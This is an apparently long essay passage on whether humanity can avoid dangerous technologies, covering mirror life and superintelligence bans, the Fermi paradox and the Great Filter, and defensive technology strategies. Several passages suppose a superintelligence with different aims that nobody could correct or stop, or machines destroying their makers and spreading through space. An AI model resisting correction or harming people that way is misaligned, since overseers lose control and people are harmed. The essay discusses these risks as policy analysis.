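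But the standard of success for a black ball would have to be much higher than in any of these cases. Korzekwa notes that the risks from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so a country that prevented nine out of ten nuclear plants would have prevented most of the danger it feared. With a black ball, a single user might cause the catastrophe. Almost every scientist who could have edited an embryo and started a pregnancy chose not to, and the norm against doing so still looks fairly successful because He Jiankui's experiment directly affected only three children. If the same experiment had been able to start a catastrophic pandemic, one person breaking the norm would have been enough to cause one.

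## Current efforts to prevent mirror life and superintelligence

Two campaigns are now trying to stop a feared technology before anyone builds it. One opposes mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. The other opposes superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The historical cases do not provide a counterexample to the filter claim, but lasting success by either campaign could.

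### Why mirror life could be dangerous

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, and on its own it should work just as well as an ordinary one. It would have to be made in a laboratory, because evolution changes organisms step by step and cannot reverse all their molecules at once.

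Immune systems detect bacteria largely through molecules that fit together, and the molecules of mirror bacteria might not fit, just as a left hand does not fit a right glove. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it barely responded to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants could be vulnerable for the same reason. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them, so mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water like an invasive species.

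The evidence for this is incomplete. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, but nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium, because none exists. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, while the evidence on immune defences is less certain. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from others vary in handedness between species, so an immune system might still recognise mirror bacteria as foreign. Mirror bacteria also could not use much of the food around them, though they could use some simple nutrients that have no handedness.

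New drugs might protect some people, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Its 38 signers worked in countries including the United States, China, India and Brazil, and included Craig Venter, a leader in sequencing the human genome. Two of the signers later wrote in Think Global Health that the group also included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

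Some of the signers who warned against mirror cells had wanted to build them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group hoping to design and build mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe supported related work. Most of the signers at first doubted that the risk was serious. Scientists who argue against their own research plans are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong.

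Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders openly refuse to pay for it. They also wanted governments to prevent the production of a few key components and consider monitoring sales of some specialized materials. They did not trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and other people could repeat the work without the safeguards.

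They asked for no new limits on most work with mirror *molecules*. The body breaks these down slowly, so medicines made from them may last longer, and chemists can produce them without any mirror organism. The proposed ban is therefore narrow and would give up very little.

### From warning to policy

In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that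 people might misuse.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, called for clear "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum to set them. In October, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* advised the European Commission that now was the time to discuss where research should stop. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has convened an international group to draft policy. Its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page lists four co-chairs, including the head of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

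These efforts are somewhat less independent than they look. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that eleven of the *Science* signers advise, requested one major workshop, helped pay for another and provides staff for the Carnegie group. But the UN and UNESCO advisers had their own reasons to take an interest and reached similar conclusions.

Scientists disagree much more about the size of the danger and about which earlier steps to forbid. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, another thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a living mirror organism, and a third thought it was too early to choose protective measures.

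The main dispute is over mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the molecular machines that make proteins in cells. They might make useful drugs cheaper to produce, but they might also bring mirror life closer. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, criticized the *Science* paper in a news story, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. But at the workshop he suggested that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

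Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted an immediate moratorium on work that would lead directly to mirror life. He thought such a moratorium should be uncontroversial, whatever people decide about ribosomes. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science foundation, likewise preferred a few narrow red lines to a broad framework that tried to anticipate every danger.

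The *Science* signers do not believe anyone is actively trying to create mirror bacteria. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, noting that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that others might try if they doubted the danger, trusted their own containment or wanted a weapon. They advise the United States to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so, and to work openly with China, since secrecy could start a race to create it. This advice is sensible because a mirror-life weapon would probably also kill the population of the country that owned it.

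### The campaign against superintelligence

People who want to prohibit superintelligence worry that if a system better than humans at planning, persuasion and research had different aims from ours, nobody could correct or stop it. Developers might discover the difference only after losing control. On this view, companies should have to show that superintelligence would be safe before they build it.

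The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signers as different as the AI pioneer Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates signed and describes the signers as the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety. More than 71,000 people have now signed.

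In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

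Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who, speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both houses in November. The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

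Some rival proposals would license or slow AI development without banning superintelligence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which is law. All three would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

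### The case against a ban

If superintelligence could be made safe, a ban would delay or prevent large benefits. Even a supporter of the Sanders bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right". About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year ban would result in about 60 million preventable deaths. The ban would still save more lives than that if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. But under a permanent ban, the total number of preventable deaths would grow every year, which makes the Future of Life Institute's conditional ban easier to defend than the permanent one in the bill.

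Opponents also argue that if one country stopped, its rivals would continue. This is a stronger reason to go ahead if a superintelligence's builder could control it, because a country that stopped might then be at a rival's mercy. If nobody could control it, winning the race would be no better than losing. Governments do not know whether it could be controlled, and systems just short of superintelligence would bring economic and military advantages either way, so each side has a reason to go a little further.

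A shared ban would remove this pressure, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Outsiders can easily see a large data centre, but they can't easily tell what its computers are doing. In a 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned of an AI arms race and called for trusted, confidential ways to verify claims about the most advanced systems. Software improvements also let developers get the same results with less computing power, so a limit on the size of data centres would become less effective over time.

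Legislators also have to define what they are banning. The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill's summary covers AI that merely matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that this would cover existing systems, which might well be true on a literal reading. According to the magazine, Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

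### How the two cases compare

| | Mirror life | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from feasibility | Probably 10 to 30 years | Leading companies aim to build it within about a decade |
| Commercial value | Little that safer methods could not provide | Potentially enormous, with profits along the way |
| Capable actors | None yet, but possibly many laboratories later | A few companies now lead, mostly in the United States and China |
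| Agreement among experts | Broad agreement not to create it, but not on the size of the risk or where to stop | Deep disagreement about both the danger and a ban |
| Detecting violations | Few early warning signs | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |

Mirror life looks much easier to prevent than superintelligence, mainly because hardly anyone has a reason to want it, and no one would lose a business if governments banned it. To stop pursuing superintelligence, a company would have to give up a product that investors have already paid it to develop, and each improvement along the way is valuable in itself. Some industry leaders have nevertheless asked governments to act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives were appealing to the United Nations when the bill appeared. A company may sincerely want everyone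 to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone.

Both bans may become harder to maintain over time. The UN advisers expect continued progress in mirror biology to lower the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of people who might attempt it. Suppose that each laboratory able to make mirror bacteria has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of doing so despite a ban. The ban would have about a 97 per cent chance of lasting thirty years if there were 100 such laboratories, but about a 5 per cent chance if there were 10,000.

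Superintelligence may be easier to control than mirror life in only one respect, which is detection. At least while it requires huge data centres, inspectors would know which buildings to visit. A mirror life project might fit inside an ordinary research institute, and Kalra and colleagues warn that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

### What would count as evidence

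Mirror life is a favorable case for prevention. If someone created a mirror bacterium despite the lack of profit, the long warning and the broad agreement against it, it would be hard to believe that people could permanently avoid more tempting technologies. That would support the filter claim's premise that a civilization cannot avoid developing dangerous technologies.

Preventing mirror life would show only that people can avoid building something few of them want. But if mirror life is existentially dangerous, preventing it permanently would refute the claim that a surviving civilization must pass through every dangerous technology. Nobody can confirm the danger by creating mirror life, but experiments on how immune cells respond to mirror molecules could partly answer the question. If they showed that immune systems cope well, never building mirror life would be a weak counterexample.

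A failure to stop superintelligence would be weaker evidence about other technologies, because the incentives to build it are unusually strong. A lasting ban would be strong evidence that people can resist even a technology of enormous commercial and military value. However, the Future of Life Institute asks for a ban only until its two conditions are met. If developers met them and then built superintelligence safely, the campaign would have succeeded, but humanity would still have passed through the danger, as the filter claim requires.

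RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published on 17 November 2026, still puts mirror life ten to thirty years away. If no one has created it by the end of 2034, that would therefore be almost no evidence of restraint. Its absence at the end of 2056 would be better evidence. Suppose the chance that someone creates it by that date is 80 per cent if restraint fails and 10 per cent if restraint works. Its absence would then be 4.5 times as likely if restraint works. The evidence would be stronger still if laboratories clearly had the ability by 2056 and had not used it.

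Earlier signs could appear by the end of 2030. By then, the main public funders in the United States, China and Europe might all have explicit rules against supporting mirror life. If someone has made a mirror ribosome by that time, another sign will be whether other scientists stop there or continue toward mirror life.

January 2029, when the next US Congress ends, is a reasonable date for judging efforts to prevent superintelligence. A ban in American law by then would be modest evidence against the filter claim, and a matching Chinese commitment with inspections of data centres would be much stronger evidence. If a company has built superintelligence by then, prevention will have failed. If nobody has built it and no effective ban exists, the most likely explanation is that it was harder to build than the companies had hoped.

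## Astronomical evidence from the absence of visible civilizations

If technology tends to destroy its makers, it may already have done so on many other planets. Astronomers have found no sign of another civilization, and some writers take this as evidence that advanced civilizations do not last.

The puzzle of why we see no other civilizations is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives 1 to 100 million years as the time a spacefaring civilization would need to spread through the galaxy. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, which is long enough for this to have happened many times.

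### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that visibly spreads across the universe. They begin with the right kind of star system and continue through self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step, and the ninth is expansion into space. Nothing around the billion trillion stars in the observable universe seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be very improbable. We have already been lucky if that step is behind us, but if it is still ahead, almost every civilization that gets as far as ours fails to expand into space.

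The last step in Hanson's argument is visible expansion, not survival. A civilization that permanently banned space settlement and then lived safely for a hundred million years would still fail that step, as would one that destroyed itself. So a Great Filter ahead of us need not be the kind of dangerous technology that the filter claim describes.

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet's cooling, but Hanson shows that this does not imply that its origin was easy and the improbable step came later. Suppose someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The attempt almost always fails, but in the rare cases where all five locks open in time, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about a quarter of an hour. Similarly, people can look back only on a history in which every step happened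 in time, so a step that happened quickly may still have been extremely improbable.

### Life on Mars as bad news

In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom argued that finding life on Mars would be bad news if it had begun independently of life on Earth. If life started twice in one solar system, it is probably common, so the improbable step that explains the absence of visible civilizations must come later.

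Suppose we think the filter is equally likely to be the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells, the evolution of intelligence, or something still ahead of us. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the first and raise the probability of a filter ahead from 25 to 33 per cent. Finding fossils of complex cells that arose independently would rule out the first two and raise it to 50 per cent. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would be lifeless. The argument fails if the Martian life is related to ours, since microbes might have travelled between the planets inside rocks, which impacts can throw from one to the other.

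Bostrom also argued that any filter ahead of us must stop nearly every advanced civilization, however different or careful they are. Suppose a million civilizations at our level had arisen near enough for us to see what became of them. If 99 per cent destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left to expand. For us to have at least a 50 per cent chance of seeing none, each civilization's chance of getting past the filter could be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million.

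War does not look reliable enough to stop nearly every civilization before it becomes visible. Some civilizations would have a single government before they invented nuclear weapons, and others would have cautious leaders or good luck. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids a devastating war or ecological disaster, but even this would leave most of the filter unexplained, he added. Some civilizations would also escape ordinary accidents by chance.

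Bostrom's better candidate for a Great Filter in our future is a technology that almost every civilization discovers before it can settle other star systems, and that almost always proves fatal. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so an experiment that would destroy one planet might destroy any other. The experiment would have to look harmless, or careful civilizations would avoid it. The strangelet disaster in Bostrom's later thought experiments would fit if it were physically possible. Knowing about the Great Filter would do little to protect us from such a discovery, because many of the civilizations that perished would presumably have known about the filter too.

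Superintelligence explains the absence of visible civilizations less well than its large share of Ord's risk estimates might suggest, because machines that destroyed their makers might spread through space themselves, and we would see them instead. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, avoids this problem by supposing that machines never become conscious and stop working once their makers die out. But a self-copying probe would not obviously need consciousness to keep going. Dougan proposes depopulation as the filter, but as with war, a small remaining group that kept having children could eventually repopulate its planet. The decline would therefore have to affect every group on almost every world.

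### Whether there is a paradox

The Fermi paradox depends on expecting many civilizations. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and the average time a civilization remains detectable. People generally use a single best guess for each factor.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how multiplying best guesses can greatly understate the chance of an empty galaxy. In its toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilization. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw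 each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but most of that comes from a minority of draws that produce crowded galaxies. In many other draws, several factors are small at once, which makes civilizations much rarer.

They then did the same with the real factors, using distributions meant to represent what scientists know. The distribution for the rate at which life begins was by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account the lack of detected civilizations, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Unsuccessful searches for signals from nearby stars raise these figures by only a few percentage points. The apparent absence of any settlement in our part of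 the galaxy raises them to as much as 99.6 and 85 per cent.

The absence of visible civilizations should most change the estimates that were most uncertain to begin with. In an analysis by Sandberg and colleagues, it lowers the median estimate of the fraction of planets that develop life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median estimate of a detectable civilization's lifetime by about half at most. They conclude that it is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

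Their conclusion depends on how little we know about the origin of life. They say it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, and discovering life that arose independently on Mars might achieve much of that. For now, many steps in our past could have been improbable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines two more candidates, the genetic code and symbolic language.

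### Loud and quiet civilizations

The sky could look empty even if some civilizations have expanded. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) begin *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* by asking instead why humanity appeared so early. If intelligent life requires n very improbable steps, the chance that a planet completes them within time t grows as t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise in the distant future.

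Hanson and colleagues propose that "grabby" civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Any civilization that evolves independently must therefore do so before the universe fills up. The model's three parameters are how often grabby civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one arising grows with time. Fitting these to what we know, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, we see none because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. Their light arrives only shortly before they do, so they have already taken most of the places from which anyone could see them.

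Civilizations that are not grabby are quiet, meaning that they stay small, die out or leave no visible mark. The model does not estimate how many quiet civilizations there are, but it shows what different numbers would imply. We should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. To expect one active there today, the ratio must be over 10 million, even if each lasts a million years. So if our galaxy has had many civilizations, almost none of them became grabby, and our own chance of doing so is probably tiny. A reasonable chance, such as 1 in 10, would imply that we have probably always been alone in the galaxy.

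The argument about earliness is open to doubt. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that in 2025 Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the idea of hard evolutionary steps. Kipping's own model does not include such steps. In it, self-spreading technology, such as self-copying probes, appears at random and moves outward at a constant speed. If it travels at a tenth of light speed and could first have appeared 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now.

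In this model, the chance that a given place is still untouched is e^(−X), where X is the expected number of launches whose effects would have reached it. When half the universe is untouched, X is about 0.7. Ten times as many launches would raise X to 7 and leave about a thousandth of the universe untouched. Since we seem to live in an untouched place, such launches are probably very rare. This inference applies whether or not the makers of the probes are still alive, so it covers runaway machines as well as deliberate settlement.

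### How the answer depends on anthropic assumptions

The reasoning so far leaves out the fact that we exist to ask the question. As with the anthropic shadow, people disagree about what to infer from that fact, and here the disagreement greatly affects the conclusion.

Suppose a region has a billion suitable planets, and we think the filter is equally likely to be early or late. If it is early, only 10 of the planets ever produce a civilization at our level, and one of those expands. If it is late, 10,000 planets do, and again just one civilization expands. An empty sky today is about equally likely either way, so seeing one leaves the odds even. But our chance of expanding is 1 in 10 if the filter is early and 1 in 10,000 if it is late.

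The *self-indication assumption* is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, which favors hypotheses with more observers in our position. The *self-sampling assumption* is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so its effect depends on who counts as an observer. The table's last row covers the case where the expanding civilization eventually has a million times the population of a young one.

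| Assumption | Weight for early filter | Weight for late filter | Probability of late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, counting only civilizations at our level | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Self-indication | 10 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| Self-sampling, counting everyone who ever lives | 0.001% | 0.99% | 99.9% |

The second row is a version of the argument in *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (Grace, 2010). The third row favors a late filter because, if the filter is early, people in young civilizations are such a tiny share of everyone who ever lives that it would be surprising to find ourselves among them. In both rows, all the pessimism comes from the anthropic assumption, because the silence itself did not change the odds.

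*SIA won't doom you*, a reply to Grace, objected that the argument ignored time, since we know roughly how old the universe is and any estimate of the filter has to take that into account. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, built time into their model and still reached a pessimistic result. They write q for the probability that a civilization at our level goes on to expand across the universe. Under the self-indication assumption, one should divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, then rescale so that the total is 1. Someone who initially thought q was equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 100 should end up 98 per cent confident that it is 1 in 100. A perfect survey of the sky that found no other civilizations would not change that conclusion.

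If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then choosing to expand, and our uncertainties about the two are independent, the same correction applies to each, and we should become more pessimistic about both survival and expansion. The size of each correction depends on how uncertain we were. Someone sure that the chance of survival was between 80 and 90 per cent would hardly change that estimate.

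Olson and Ord point out that their reasoning also leads to a testable prediction, that intergalactic travel is slow. The reasoning weights each possible speed by the inverse of its cube, so someone who initially thought a tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9 per cent confident in the lower figure. Evidence that much faster craft are practical would discredit both the prediction and the pessimism about survival.

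There are already good reasons to doubt the self-indication assumption. Bostrom's best-known objection is that it would let a philosopher be almost certain of a physical theory just because the theory implied vastly more observers than its rival, regardless of the experimental evidence. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that the assumption also undermines Grace's conclusion, because it favors worlds with huge numbers of computer simulations of people like us, and an empty sky inside a simulation would be little evidence about the universe outside. Grace's conclusion is a poor basis for estimating the danger of any technology because it moves from 50 to 99.9 per cent depending on the choice of a disputed principle.

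### Survivors we would not see

In the 1970s, Sagan considered the argument that we see no sign of other civilizations because they destroy themselves. He wrote in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that despair on these grounds was "quite premature", because it depended on guessing the intentions of beings far more advanced than us. They might have a rule against interfering with younger civilizations, or lose interest in travel once they had conquered death. We might also fail to recognize their works. Radio astronomers had also examined fewer than 1,000 stars by then.

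The last of these reasons has weakened. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that such results count against civilizations that harvest energy on the scale of a galaxy, but do not rule out machines that spread quietly.

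Long-lived civilizations might be hard to see for several other reasons. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species, so that only those that stop growing last. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), advanced civilizations might lie dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that technology reaches its limits at a fairly modest level, which leaves civilizations with little ability or reason to explore the galaxy.

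Hanson objects that explanations based on choice must be as reliable as those based on destruction. Even if nearly everyone on a planet prefers to stay home, a few dissenters could leave and multiply, unless some authority stopped them for millions of years. This is a strong objection to using either restraint or war to explain the whole silence. It does not apply to a physical limit on travel, which would affect every civilization equally and kill none of them. Nor is it a problem if civilizations are rare, because then only a few need to have stayed home.

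Sagan and Hanson also disagreed about what a radio message from another civilization would mean. Sagan thought it would show that a species can survive "technological adolescence", since the senders would probably be far older than we are. Hanson thought it would be bad news, because it would suggest that reaching our stage is easy and expanding beyond it is hard. Both can be right, since a message from an ancient civilization nearby would make it more likely that we can survive and less likely that we will ever spread across the galaxy. Unless the senders told us, we would still not know whether they had survived every dangerous technology or had never developed some of them.

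The absence of visible civilizations limits the share of civilizations that are likely to become visible, but the limit depends on how many there have been. If a million had reached our level within view and none had become visible, we could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in a million do. If ours is the first, the empty sky is not evidence of what usually happens to civilizations like ours. Astronomers also cannot tell from a quiet planet whether its people gave up a dangerous invention, were killed by it or never evolved. Physical remains might help distinguish these cases, and Davies and Wagner have suggested searching existing images of the Moon for alien artifacts.

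## Proposals to change the order in which technologies arrive

Even if people eventually invent every dangerous technology, they may have some control over which arrives first. A vaccine can prevent a pandemic if it exists before the engineered virus does, but if it arrives five years later, it can only help the survivors. Several proposals for improving humanity's chances therefore concern the timing of inventions, and they could work even if no invention can be prevented permanently.

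### Closing the gap between weapon and defence

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. If a protective technology can't arrive before the dangerous one, a shorter gap between them leaves less time for something to go wrong.

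Suppose a new weapon carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until someone develops a defence. If the defence arrives 36 months after the weapon, the chance of surviving the gap is 0.98^36, or about 48 per cent. If it arrives after 12 months, the chance is about 78 per cent. Speeding up the defence by two years and delaying the weapon by two years have the same effect. With five such weapons, one after another, shortening each gap from 36 to 12 months raises the chance of surviving them all from about 3 per cent to about 30 per cent, although the civilization still invents all five.

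The strategy depends on the textures and elastic bands that Bostrom adds to the urn, because nobody can favor white balls without some clue to their color. He also makes the urn long and narrow because some technologies have to come out before others, and this order gives people some warning of what is next. Finally, he replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors hoping for "gold and glory, and citations", so if one scientist leaves a dangerous ball alone, another may draw it.

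Even so, a short delay has some value. In the example with the 36-month gap, a scientist whose refusal delayed the weapon by one month would raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point.

Timing also determines the political conditions in which an invention appears. Delaying a weapon helps if governments are gradually getting better at handling dangerous technologies, even when nobody is working on a defence against it. But a delay could do harm if relations between the great powers are getting worse.

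### Defences, safety features and substitutes

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four coauthors have tried to make the principle usable by governments and funders. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, distinguish technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it:

- Defensive technologies limit the harm that another technology can do, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
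- Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Substitutes matter most for the filter claim, because they can remove the reason to build something dangerous. If chemists can make mirror-image drugs cheaply without mirror bacteria, drug companies have no use for the bacteria.

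The approach requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their main precedent is low-emission energy, which governments promoted long after fossil fuels had spread around the world. *Differential technology development* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

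### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related program called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that Buterin puts more emphasis than Bostrom on speeding up defence and less on slowing down offence.

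Buterin also wants protection that does not depend on a powerful central authority. He argues that when attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may never give up power. The authority can also be the source of the danger, as in his example that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up published a year later, describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and cheap testers detect the new virus within days. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester finds the virus and stay home when they are infected, and the outbreak dies out.

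Such measures work better together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number to 1.5, the outbreak still grows. If instead 60 per cent of infected people isolate completely, the number falls to 1.2 and the outbreak still grows. With both measures, the number falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks.

In January 2025, Buterin cited progress on open-source vaccines, more interest in indoor air quality, and a first large meeting of people working on different kinds of defence. A British startup program has since adopted the similar name def/acc. This is evidence that the idea attracts people and money, but it is too early to tell whether defence is improving faster than attack.

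The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that building better defences might be enough if superintelligence were fifty years away, but if it is only about six years away, someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin responded with two proposals. The first is to make people legally liable for harm done by their AI systems. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers.

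The stronger proposal is a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week. A single approval would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. Buterin considers both proposals temporary, because within about five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

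### Protection against engineered pandemics

Far-ultraviolet lamps are one of several existing pandemic defences that fit these proposals. They use light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres to inactivate viruses and bacteria in the air. The light barely penetrates skin, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. Companies sell them, but few public buildings use them, and researchers are still studying how much ozone they produce indoors. Their main advantage is that they should work against an airborne virus that nobody foresaw.

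Outbreak detection has also improved. During the Covid pandemic, many countries began testing sewage for the coronavirus. Such tests find only the viruses they are designed to detect. Pilot programs now sequence all kinds of genetic material in sewage, which could reveal an unfamiliar virus, but this is expensive and may not work until many people are infected.

Screening DNA orders makes it harder to obtain a dangerous virus. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In 2024 the United States announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but in his May 2025 order on pathogen research, President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules. Laboratories can avoid the suppliers by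 buying a machine that makes DNA. Bostrom would prefer a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone.

### Whether superintelligence should come first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies, because it could help people manage them. He had made the same argument about nanotechnology in 2002, saying that a superintelligence could quickly design defences against self-replicating nanorobots, but that getting nanorobots first would do little to make superintelligence safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) examines the 2002 passage closely.

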